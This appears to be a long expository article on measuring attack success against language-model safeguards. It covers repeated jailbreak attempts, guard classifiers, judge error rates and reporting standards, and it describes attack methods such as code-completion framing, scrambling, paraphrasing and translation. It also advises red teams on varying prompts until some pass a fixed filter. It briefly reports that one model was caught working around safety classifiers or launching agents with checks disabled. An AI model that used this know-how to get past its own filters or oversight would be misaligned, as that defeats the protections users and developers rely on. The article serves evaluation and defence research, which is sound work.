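The last column assumes that each new prompt has its own independent 5% chance of passing, which is optimistic for rewordings of one request.

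Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argued in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that repeated tries wear down randomised image classifiers. If a classifier labels an image correctly with probability p on each try, it gets all N tries right with probability p^N. They called this the nag factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. Fixing the random numbers in advance removes this weakness and leaves average first-try accuracy unchanged, but it can make a defence weaker against optimised attacks. The random version of one defence, which adds noise to an image and then removes it, withstood an optimised attack on 88% of images, compared with 67% for the fixed version. Rotating between three fixed noise patterns recovered the difference.

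Real filters range from completely fixed to slightly random. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 requests, half of them harmful, to several moderation systems and then sent each request twice more. GPT-6 Astra, used as a filter, changed its decision on 7.5% of the repeats, and four other general-purpose models did so on 4.8 to 8.6%. In a similar test with emails, Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier gave the same answer on all 400 repeats. A commercial filter called Jev changed its severity score on 75% of repeats but its decision on only 1%, because small changes in the score rarely crossed a cut-off.

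A guard model's verdicts can vary little even when they are sampled. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that resampling a guard model's written reasoning five times changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text. This average doesn't measure how often a blocked harmful prompt would eventually pass if retried, since a few borderline prompts may account for most of the changes.

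### Changing the form and changing the wording

In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues measured weakness to variety and weakness to repetition separately. ("Depth" in the title means the form of the request, not repetition.) Every condition had 100 goals with 100 attempts each, on open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One defence, SAGE, instructs the target to check the request for harm and then either refuse or answer in the same response. The other, Llama Guard 3, reads only the prompt and either blocks it with a standard refusal or passes it on.

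The table gives the number of goals reached on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Form of the request | Prompts sent per goal | No defence | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | One, repeated | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Plain, scrambled | About 100 different | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Plain, paraphrased | About 100 different | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| Code completion | One, repeated | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Code completion, paraphrased | About 100 different | 99 | 74 | 57 |

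Under SAGE, changing a repeated plain request to the code-completion form raised the number of goals reached from 7 to 67. Paraphrasing the request within that form raised it only to 74 (95% interval for the change, −2 to +16). Under Llama Guard 3, the same paraphrasing raised the number from 13 to 57 (95% interval for the change, +34 to +54). Once the wording varied, the code-completion form made little difference under Llama Guard 3 (52 against 57, an unresolved gap).

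The code-completion form is a distinct attack from the plain request, but a paraphrase of either counts as the same attack. Breaking SAGE required a distinct attack, repeated many times. One code-completion attempt succeeded on 4.7% of the goals, ten on 28% and 100 on 67%. Repeating a weak attack achieved little, and scrambling it did no better. Many prompts broke Llama Guard 3 without a new technique.

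Other filters respond differently to different techniques. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a filter that blocks text made of improbable word sequences. It stopped all 100 prompts that ended in a machine-optimised string, but none of the 100 written in fluent sentences. A team that spent its whole budget on the first attack would have judged the filter perfect, and a team that spent it on the second would have judged it useless. They also tested a guard classifier around Vicuna-7B, a model from 2023. A search over fluent prompts succeeded on 3% of attempts, while an attack in which a language model rewrote its own prompts succeeded on 19% with a thirtieth of the search budget.

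### What counts as a new test of a classifier

Zhang and colleagues describe the useful attempts against a classifier as independent probes, meaning prompts that each give it a fresh chance to make a mistake. Repetition provided few such probes against Llama Guard 3. When they sent it the same code-completion prompt 100 times for each goal, the prompt passed every time for 10 goals and never for 86, and the verdict varied for only four.

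Scrambled requests passed Llama Guard 3 much less often than the repeated prompt (2.6% of the time against 13.2%), but they got through at least once for more goals (53 against 14). If each scramble had independently had a 2.6% chance of passing, at least one would have passed for about 93 goals. The actual 53 suggests that some goals were much harder to get past the classifier than others, however the program scrambled them.

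The number of different strings is a poor guide to the number of probes. Scrambling and paraphrasing both gave about 100 different prompts per goal, but their order reversed between two classifiers:

| Classifier | Goals with a scramble that passed | Goals with a paraphrase that passed |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 93 | 67 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 53 | 86 |

The researchers had predicted that paraphrases would do better against both. A change in wording helps only if it alters something the particular classifier responds to. For the same reason, a defender can't easily limit an attacker to one probe. When the team added a clean-up step in front of WildGuard to standardise letter case and spacing, all 100 scrambles of each request remained distinct.

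An attack that gets past the classifier can still fail, because the target may refuse. Of the 53 goals for which a scramble passed Llama Guard 3, 16 produced a harmful response. Most often just one scramble per goal had passed, so the target had answered only once. With the code-completion form, attacks passed the classifier for 14 goals and succeeded on 13 of them.

Repetition helps at this second step. With WildGuard screening prompts, the repeated code-completion prompt passed for 60 goals, which capped the success rate at 60%. One attempt per goal succeeded on 26% of all goals, and 100 attempts per goal succeeded on 58%. A team facing a fixed classifier can therefore vary its prompts until some pass, then repeat those to sample the target's answers.

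A filter that reads only the prompt blocks the same prompts whichever model it protects, so the team can also reuse those test results across models. WildGuard passed prompts for the same number of goals on all three targets tested, 93 for scrambling and 60 for code completion. Alotaibi and Ahmed found identical block rates on two targets for three prompt-only filters. But a detector that reads the target's internal activations blocked none of the fluent prompts on one target and 49% on the other, so the team would have to retest that kind of filter on every model.

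### Taking the randomness away

Repeated tries could have beaten SAGE because the target samples its answers, as any target does, or because it also samples the verdict. Zhang and colleagues compared these explanations by repeating the code-completion attack at temperature 1 and at temperature zero. Their main comparison was with SelfDefend, a defence that uses a separate model, always at temperature zero, to check the request. The table gives the number of goals reached at temperature 1, then at zero.

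| Target | No defence | SAGE | SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

(SAGE's 59 on Llama-3.1-8B differs from the earlier 67 because the researchers had since corrected a mistake in their code-completion prompt.)

On Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker lost 73% of the goals under SAGE when the randomness was removed, 38% under SelfDefend and 14% with no defence. The loss was clearly larger under SAGE than under SelfDefend on the three smaller models. It was also larger on the 70-billion-parameter model, but that gap could be due to chance.

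The result partly follows from the setup, since changing the target's temperature cannot affect a checker that always runs at zero, but the experiment does measure the size of the effect. The undefended target is also an imperfect comparison, because about half of all attempts on it succeed, so greedy decoding will often succeed too. Under SAGE, only about four in 100 attempts succeeded for the typical goal that the attack reached on Llama-3.1-8B, so greedy decoding would usually fail. Any defence that made successes this rare would show a large drop under greedy decoding.

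SelfDefend is a fairer comparison. It also let only a few percent of attempts succeed, but those successes came on the roughly 20 goals whose prompt had passed, and most of them survived at temperature zero. A third defence, LLM Self Defense, has the target check its finished answer in a separate call. It lost a smaller share of its goals than SAGE on each of the three smaller models, but it initially let the attacker reach far more goals. The researchers recommend that developers keep the check separate from the answer and make its verdict deterministic. They did not measure how many harmless requests this would block or how much it would slow the service.

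### When the stopping rate misleads

In this experiment, SAGE on Gemma-2-9B stopped 99.8% of attempts, while Llama Guard 3 around the same model stopped 95.6%. A single attempt was about 19 times more likely to succeed behind Llama Guard 3. But after 100 attempts per goal, the attacker had reached 12 goals under SAGE and 10 under Llama Guard 3.

The explanation is that the successes were spread differently across goals. SAGE allowed about 23 successes on 12 goals, while Llama Guard 3 allowed about 444 on only 10. If the same successes had been equally likely on every goal, the attacker would have reached about 21 goals under SAGE and 99 under Llama Guard 3. The difference between 12 and 10 goals is too small to show which defence is better against repetition, but it does show that the stopping rate can't settle the question.

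An attempt counts as stopped if it produced no harmful response, whatever the reason, so these rates also don't measure how well either defence detects harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 blocked 92.5% of the attempts, and the target refused or failed on a further 3%. SAGE never blocks anything itself, so with SAGE every refusal came from the target.

Another defence, SemanticSmooth, paraphrases each request five times and takes a vote on the responses. On Llama-3.1-8B it cut the success rate per attempt from 50% to 33%, but the number of goals reached within 100 attempts fell only from 95 to 93. A safety instruction in the prompt can be just as weak against repetition. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested one on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that repeated attempts were nearly independent. It calculates that the instruction would lower the chance of success within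 ten attempts from 99.8% to 99.5%.

### A hundred copies of one attempt

An experiment on repetition is only valid if something can change between attempts. Zhang and colleagues found copied attempts in their early data, where almost nothing could change because the code-completion attack sent one fixed prompt per goal to a target at temperature zero. The mistake was hard to notice because every stored response was genuine and looked normal. The researchers found it when they counted the different prompts sent for each goal, which came to one for code completion and 100 for scrambling. An audit of 95 sets of results found the same fault in six of the 18 sets from that round and in matching sets from three earlier rounds. The fault invalidated the success rates for 100 attempts but not those for single attempts.

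Copied attempts can make a target look much safer than it is, because 100 copied failures are evidence of only one.

The researchers check for copies by dividing the number of distinct responses per goal by N, but this ratio can also be low when the data are valid. A filter's canned refusals lower it, as does a target that refuses in nearly the same words each time, and one modified version of SAGE lowered it to 0.79. A low ratio should therefore prompt a closer look at the data rather than automatic rejection.

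A moderately high ratio is no guarantee either, because rounding alone can produce different text. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts with greedy decoding and got a different response to 6.3% of them, with the two versions typically identical for about the first 450 characters. Counting distinct prompts as well as distinct responses, and recording the temperature, would catch most such cases.

### How far these results reach

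The comparison of form and wording covers one target with 8 billion parameters, and no target in the study was a frontier model. A single judge, GPT-5-mini, scored all the main results, and a different judge would have changed some of the SAGE figures by up to 10 goals. Small counts were also unstable. A rerun of the code-completion attack under SAGE on Gemma-2-9B reached 8 goals, down from 15.

Many of the successes were not very harmful. The researchers regraded the successful responses under SAGE, counting a goal only if at least one response gave specific, usable details. The total fell from 67 goals to 24 on Llama-3.1-8B, from 22 to 8 on Qwen2.5-7B, from 22 to 6 on Llama-3.3-70B, and from 15 to 1 on Gemma-2-9B. SAGE is still clearly weak on Llama-3.1-8B by this standard, but the result on Gemma-2-9B is consistent with no serious failures.

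The study also does not show how the defences would work together. Llama Guard 3 blocked most of the repeated code-completion prompts that broke SAGE, so combining the two defences might help. But paraphrased code-completion prompts reached 74 goals under SAGE and 57 under Llama Guard 3, and nobody has tested the paraphrased prompts against both at once.

### What to find out before dividing the budget

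A small pilot can show whether a defence gives the same verdict every time it sees the same prompt. The team could take 50 blocked prompts and resend each one ten times. If every prompt had even a 1% chance of passing on each try, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of the 500 repeats passed. A canned refusal makes the results easy to score, because it distinguishes a block by the filter from a refusal by the target. Without one, the developer may have to explain whether the check is a separate call and at what temperature it runs.

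The team should also find out which goals the filter lets through without any attack. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), a classifier labelled 116 of 300 HarmBench requests as safe, and the system applied its defence only to requests labelled harmful. For those 116 goals, the team would be testing the undefended model and could start repeating its strongest attack immediately.

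A team can find out which changes get past a fixed filter by trying a few dozen prompts of each type (paraphrases, scrambles and distinct techniques) on the goals the filter blocks. This needs no judge, because the team only counts the goals for which at least one prompt passed. The team can then put most of its attempts into the changes that work and save some for repeating the prompts that pass.

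When a defence samples its verdict, the team should first look for a technique that works at least occasionally, trying each one several times because even a strong attack may fail at first. SAGE stopped the code-completion attack more than 95% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, so a single try would usually have failed. Ten tries at each of ten goals would have averaged about five successes, enough to justify repeating that attack across the whole benchmark.

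## Judge errors and the figures developers publish

Each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. ASR@N counts a goal as reached if the judge marks even one of N responses as harmful, so an error rate that hardly matters with one attempt per goal can account for most of the reported successes when N is large.

Let f be the judge's false-positive rate, the chance that it marks a harmless response as harmful. If a target never produces anything harmful and the judge's mistakes are independent, the share of goals that the attack appears to reach is

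1 − (1 − f)^N

With f = 0.5%, this harmless target appears to fail on 39% of goals after 100 attempts at each, and on more than 99% after 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a 1% error rate and 50 attempts produce false successes on 39.5% of goals.

Finding a good enough judge is hard. Keeping the false ASR@1000 below 5% requires an f of about one in 20,000. To demonstrate such a low rate in advance, a team would have to hand-label nearly 60,000 harmless responses and find that the judge got every one right.

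### Errors that cluster on a few goals

Real judges make more mistakes on some goals than on others. One may handle most goals well but keep misreading fictional stories about crime, for example. The table shows the false ASR@N on a harmless target for three judges with the same average error rate of 0.5%.

| Attempts per goal | 0.5% error on every goal | 1% error on half the goals | 10% error on one goal in 20 |
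|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| 100 | 39% | 32% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% | 5% |

For a given average error rate, judge errors inflate ASR@N most when they are spread evenly across goals, again by Jensen's inequality. Clustered errors inflate it less but are harder to notice. If the judge in the second column wrongly flags a response, ten fresh responses to the same prompt have only a 5% chance of producing another false success. For the error-prone goals in the last column, the chance is 65%. So although repeating successful attacks separates reliable ones from lucky ones, it can't be relied on to distinguish a real weakness from clustered judge errors.

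Judges also miss harmful responses, but repetition makes random misses matter less. If a prompt has an elicitation probability of 1% and the judge catches 80% of harmful responses, the measured chance of success within 100 attempts is 55% instead of 63%. After 1,000 attempts, both are practically 100%. But if the judge never recognises a certain kind of harm, the measured success rate for that harm stays at zero however many attempts the team makes.

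### Checking the hits by hand

Most attempts on a well-defended target fail, so checking the hits by hand takes much less work than perfecting the judge. With 100 goals, 100 attempts at each and f = 0.5%, the judge would wrongly flag about 50 of the 10,000 responses from a harmless target. A person can read those 50 in an afternoon and reject them all.

This works only if the program keeps going after a false hit. Suppose each attempt at a goal has a 0.1% chance of truly succeeding and the judge has the same 0.5% error rate. The chance of at least one true success in 1,000 attempts is 63%. But about five of every six hits will be false, so a program that stops at its first hit will usually stop at a false one. After human review, only about 17% of such goals would count as reached. A team can avoid this by resuming the attack whenever a reviewer rejects a hit, or by always making all N attempts.

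There is also a purely arithmetical correction. If the judge catches a share t of harmful responses, then Chouldechova and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both write the chance that it marks a response as harmful as

a = t × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for the elicitation probability gives

p = (a − f) / (t − f)

The formula is useful for common failures but too imprecise for rare ones. Suppose the judge marks 0.7% of responses as harmful, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged five of 1,000 harmless responses in an earlier check. The formula then gives p = 0.22%. But five mistakes in 1,000 are consistent with a true f from about 0.2% to 1.2%, so p could be between zero and about 0.6%.

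A panel of judges can reduce the number of transcripts people have to read. If three judges each had an independent 0.5% error rate, a majority vote would be wrong about 0.0075% of the time, and the false ASR@1000 would fall from 99% to 7%. Judges built on similar models probably share many mistakes, so the real gain will be smaller.

AI4I (2026), the red-team study of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, used a panel of three judge models to recheck every apparent success. This was necessary because, in 50,000 attempts using fixed disguises of a request's text, a single judge that was wrong 0.5% of the time would have produced about 250 false successes, far more than the 80 confirmed on Opus 4.8 and the 17 on Fable 5.

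Checking hits corrects only false positives. To estimate how many harmful responses the judge misses, someone also has to read a random sample of the responses it marked as harmless. The readers need a clear definition of harmful behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues note that studies seldom define it precisely, and without a definition it makes little sense to ask how accurate a judge is.

Judges that are accurate on ordinary conversations may be less accurate on attacks. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, cite work by Schwinn and colleagues that found language-model judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance at rating responses to adversarial prompts.

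### Three judges and one benchmark

Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges in October 2026, using eight attacks, 50 harmful requests and three small open-weight models. The first judge used keyword matching and only checked for refusal phrases. The second was a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The third, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, followed written instructions to score how specific and convincing each answer was, and gave refusals zero.

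In one experiment, researchers sent each request unchanged to Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, and drew 100 responses at temperature 0.8. With a single response per request, no judge counted any successes. With 100, keyword matching counted successes on 100% of the requests, the classifier on 80% and Qwen3 on 50%. One of the researchers also read the responses and informally estimated the rate at about 42% by his own standards.

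Repetition uncovered harmful responses that a single try had missed, but roughly half of the successes the keyword judge counted were false. Some were incoherent text containing words from the request. A test with one response per goal could easily hide this fault. A judge that wrongly passed 4% of responses would have a 13% chance of reporting no successes on 50 harmless responses. With 100 harmless responses per goal, the same judge would count about 98% of goals as reached.

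The judges disagreed even more about an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Averaged over the three models, its success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching, the highest of the eight attacks, and 2.7% under Qwen3, the lowest. On one model, 31 of the 50 responses chosen for grading had only translated the request back into English. No judge was consistently the strictest. An attack called DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of science fiction, scored zero under the classifier and 37% under Qwen3.

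Qwen3 also wrote or helped select prompts for two of the attacks it later graded. An adaptive search that uses a judge's scores can learn to exploit that judge's mistakes, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a separate judge for final grading where possible.

How a team allocates its attempts can change a ranking as much as the judge can. On Vicuna 7B, also from 2023, the researchers compared DeepInception with an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request. They first allowed DeepInception one response per goal, while the rewriting attack could run five separate searches of up to five revisions each. They then limited both attacks to five responses per goal, which left the rewriting attack with a single search.

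| Set-up | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| One response; five searches of up to five revisions | 32% | 64% |
| Five responses; one search of up to five revisions | 66% | 16% |

Rewriting went from 32 percentage points ahead to 50 behind. It had fewer starting points as well as fewer responses, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a smaller budget from that of a different search. DeepInception's gain is easier to interpret because the only change was four more tries. If every goal had a 32% chance of success per response, five responses would have succeeded on 85% of goals. The actual figure was 66%, which suggests that some goals were much harder than others.

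These gaps are too large to be explained by sampling error, even with only 50 goals. But the researchers did not repeat the complete runs, and nobody has checked this Qwen3 judge against human labels on these attacks, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the reversal.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two rates to estimate quantities that are sensible to compare. Comparing ASR@392 with ASR@1, as in the Llama 2 example, fails this condition, as would comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an older drug's three-year rate. The second, measurement validity, requires the goals and the judge to capture the harm the team says it is measuring.

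To make the Llama 2 comparison fairer, they suggest counting 392 of the 500 strings that the optimisation attack produced along the way, instead of only the last one. They argue that any attack with N attempts should have to beat N plain requests. They sent Llama 2 7B each of 160 unmodified requests 50 times, at a temperature of 2, and reached 83% of the goals. In other researchers' earlier comparison of 17 attacks, the best reached 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and most reached less than 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. A temperature of 2 also tends to produce garbled text, which the judge might have misclassified in some cases. Still, the result makes it doubtful that most of those attacks worked better than asking repeatedly.

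Some of the 160 requests were not harmful. In the earlier comparison, a single plain request succeeded 31 to 52% of the time, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and found that only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited. Seven were borderline, and two were acceptable. A target should answer acceptable requests, so including them raises the ASR at every N without revealing a weakness.

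Using one judge for every target can still produce an unfair comparison. In an example from the paper, two models both fail on half of all attempts, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. For the first model, it catches 76% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. It therefore reports failure rates of 46% and 60%. Something similar happened with Claude 2.1, another model from 2023, when two judges often mistook its unusual way of responding safely for compliance.

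Attacks can cause the same problem, for example if strings of random characters make the target produce text that looks compliant. Repeated tries then make the difference in judge errors between attacks much larger. If two attacks never work, but the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the responses to one and 1% to the other, their reported ASR@100 will be about 10% and 63%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each target and, where it matters, each attack.

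None of this applies to red teaming that only aims to show that a failure exists, because one transcript that a competent person has checked is enough.

### Any success or every success

Monteuuis and colleagues, who work at Qualcomm, propose a much stricter way of counting. They had noticed that prompts from attacks with a published success rate of 80% might work only five times in ten when sent again. Their measure, Consistency for Attack Success, counts a prompt only if all k tries succeed. If p varies between prompts, the two ways of counting give

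any of k: 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

all of k: E[p^k]

In ten tries, a prompt with a success probability of p = 0.5 per try succeeds at least once 99.9% of the time, but succeeds on all ten only 0.1% of the time. Even a prompt with p = 0.9 succeeds on all ten only 35% of the time.

The experiments used four attacks, five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and two sizes of the Llama Guard classifier as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The rate for PAIR fell from 96% to 80%.

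This drop measures the judge's inconsistency rather than the target's. With the judge at temperature zero, the success rate was the same after ten verdicts as after one, so the repeated tries must have been new verdicts on the same response. For Crescendo, an attack that builds up to its request over several turns of conversation, the judge gave ten harmful verdicts out of ten on 86% of prompts at temperature zero and 32% at temperature 1. At least some of the tests used only ten requests, so a single changed verdict could move a result by ten points.

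Running a judge at temperature zero makes its verdicts repeatable but not necessarily correct. Requiring ten harmful verdicts removes random false positives but increases false negatives. A judge that recognises a harmful response 95% of the time would do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time.

Monteuuis and colleagues also applied the rule while searching for attacks, where each try was a new response from the target. When they accepted a prompt only after ten successes in a row, instead of after one, the rate at which accepted prompts later succeeded ten times out of ten rose by 12 to 30 points. This resembles repeating the hits from a broad screening, except that it discards every prompt that fails even once.

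The right count depends on the attacker. Someone who needs a single harmful answer can ignore 99 refusals, so "any of k" is the relevant figure. Someone who builds a prompt into an automated tool, or sells it to others, needs it to work nearly every time, so "all of k" is more relevant. For tail risk, "all of k" is nearly useless on its own, because a prompt that works 1% of the time would almost never succeed ten times in a row but would probably succeed at least once in 100 attempts. A report that gives the number of successes for each prompt lets readers calculate either figure.

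### Results by number of attempts

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of whether prompt injection could make an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, do something harmful. The tests used AgentDojo and some of CAISI's own scenarios. Across five harmful tasks, the average attack success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts.

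If every attempt had had a 57% chance of success in every scenario, 25 attempts would have produced at least one success in practically all of them. The rate rose to only 80%, so attacks succeeded often in some scenarios and failed repeatedly in others. The average also didn't account for severity, because sending a harmless email to a stranger and stealing a user's files each counted as one task. File theft had a low success rate but would do far more damage.

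New attacks made a bigger difference than repetition. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks on a random subset of tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace, then tested them on the remaining tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings. The 70-point gain from new attacks and the 23-point gain from repetition come from different sets of tasks, and the first also required days of skilled work, so they don't show how many repeated tries a new attack is worth. They do suggest that repeating the 11% attack would have been a poor substitute for looking for a better one.

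Anthropic has published similar figures. According to VentureBeat, the company's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives prompt-injection results by type of task, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. When the agent operated a graphical computer interface, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

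A reader can learn much more from these numbers than from the 17.8% alone. At least a fifth of the cases without safeguards withstood 200 attempts, so their elicitation probabilities must be far below the average. With both figures, one can also fit a Beta distribution, as in SABER, and make a forecast that the first figure alone would not allow: a success rate of about 89% after 2,000 attempts, if the attempts are independent.

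### Averages, rankings and claims of robustness

Other published figures average over all attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results for three versions of GPT-5.6 from an August 2026 update to OpenAI's system card. When attackers hid instructions in material that an agent reads, the average success rate was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

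The 3.77% figure is an average per attempt, so it doesn't show how much repetition would raise the risk. After 100 independent attempts, the share of scenarios with at least one success could be anywhere from 3.77% to 98%, depending on how evenly the successes are spread across scenarios. GPT-Red's 84% success rate on GPT-5.1 is the share of scenarios with at least one success, not the share of attempts that succeeded.

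Refusal rates have the same limitation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request had the same 8.5% chance of getting past Astra, six attempts would produce at least one non-refusal about as often as a single attempt on Sol, but the average doesn't show whether the chance is the same for every request. A response that isn't a refusal may also be useless to an attacker, as the translated requests showed.

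OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions. The claim is based on offline tests and on jailbreak testing by people inside and outside the company. Human testing can include adaptive attacks, which makes it more demanding than a fixed set of prompts. However, a general claim of robustness can't be used to estimate how often a determined attacker would succeed.

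Anthropic's summaries also contain rankings. Its June 2026 card says Mythos 5 had Anthropic's best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 called Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. A ranking shows which model did better but not how often it failed, which could be on 1% or 30% of attempts.

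The September summary also states that Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. What this rules out depends on how many independent searches failed, because thousands of attempts within one search may count as only one independent try.

The same summary also reports that, during use inside the company, monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks, or starting other agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Because this figure measures behaviour in ordinary work, it is closer than any red-team result to what a developer needs for estimating accidental failures. At a million completions a day, a rate of 0.01% would be 100 cases, plus any that the monitoring missed.

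### What competitions and adaptive attackers add

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition hosted by Gray Swan, which analysed the results with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model.

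That is strong evidence that no model was immune, but it puts almost no limit on how often each one failed. If the attempts were evenly spread, each model faced about 19,000, and a single success was enough to count it as vulnerable. A judge with a 0.5% error rate would also have produced about 100 false successes on each model, so a finding of "at least one success" is reliable only if someone confirms the successes. The differences between models are more informative: CAISI reports that the number of successful attacks varied sharply from model to model and did not consistently fall as models became more capable.

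Participants' attacks that had worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. A team with several targets could therefore develop distinct attacks on the most robust one and then try them on the others, with little work beyond running them.

On recent Claude models, adaptive attacks accounted for almost all the successes that AI4I confirmed. They usually worked within one or two revisions of a prompt, and further revisions added little. An ASR@N curve for such an attack would rise quickly and then flatten, a pattern that the average for fixed disguises would not have shown.

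### What a report should state

A reader who wants to infer tail risk from a test needs the following information.

| What to state | What can go wrong if it is missing |
|---|---|
| The number of distinct attacks, and how the team chose them | A thousand failures of one technique look like failures of a thousand techniques |
| Attempts with each attack at each goal | A 60% success rate could come from one attempt or from 90 attempts that each have a 1% chance |
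| Sampling settings for the target and any defence, including temperature and random seeds | A hundred attempts may be copies of one |
| The stopping rule, including what happens after a false hit | Early stopping can hide later successes or bias the success rate |
| The judge, its error rates on these targets and attacks, and how many hits people checked | Many of the successes at large N may be false |
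| Success at several values of N, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 | Readers can't tell whether success has levelled off or is still rising |

Monteuuis and colleagues have a shorter list, in which the judge's temperature and the number of consecutive successes required are always reported. They treat the target's temperature as secondary because changing it did not alter their ranking of attacks. That is reasonable for ranking attacks, but not for estimating the tail, since temperature had a large effect on success within 49 tries in the Llama 2 experiment.

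Even a stated temperature of zero doesn't establish whether repeated tries produced identical responses. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each at that setting. The responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time on Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% on Sonnet 4.6. A report should also give the number of distinct responses, which helps reveal duplicate attempts.

The most useful addition would be a table of successes and attempts for every combination of attack and goal. If each combination had the same number of attempts and testing did not stop early, readers could use the table to calculate ASR at any N up to the number tested, count only prompts that always worked, or fit their own forecast. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend keeping every prompt and response in order, including failed calls and retries, and collecting the same number of responses to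 the unmodified requests.

Even complete records contain no evidence about attacks the team never tried, so the table lists the number of distinct attacks first.
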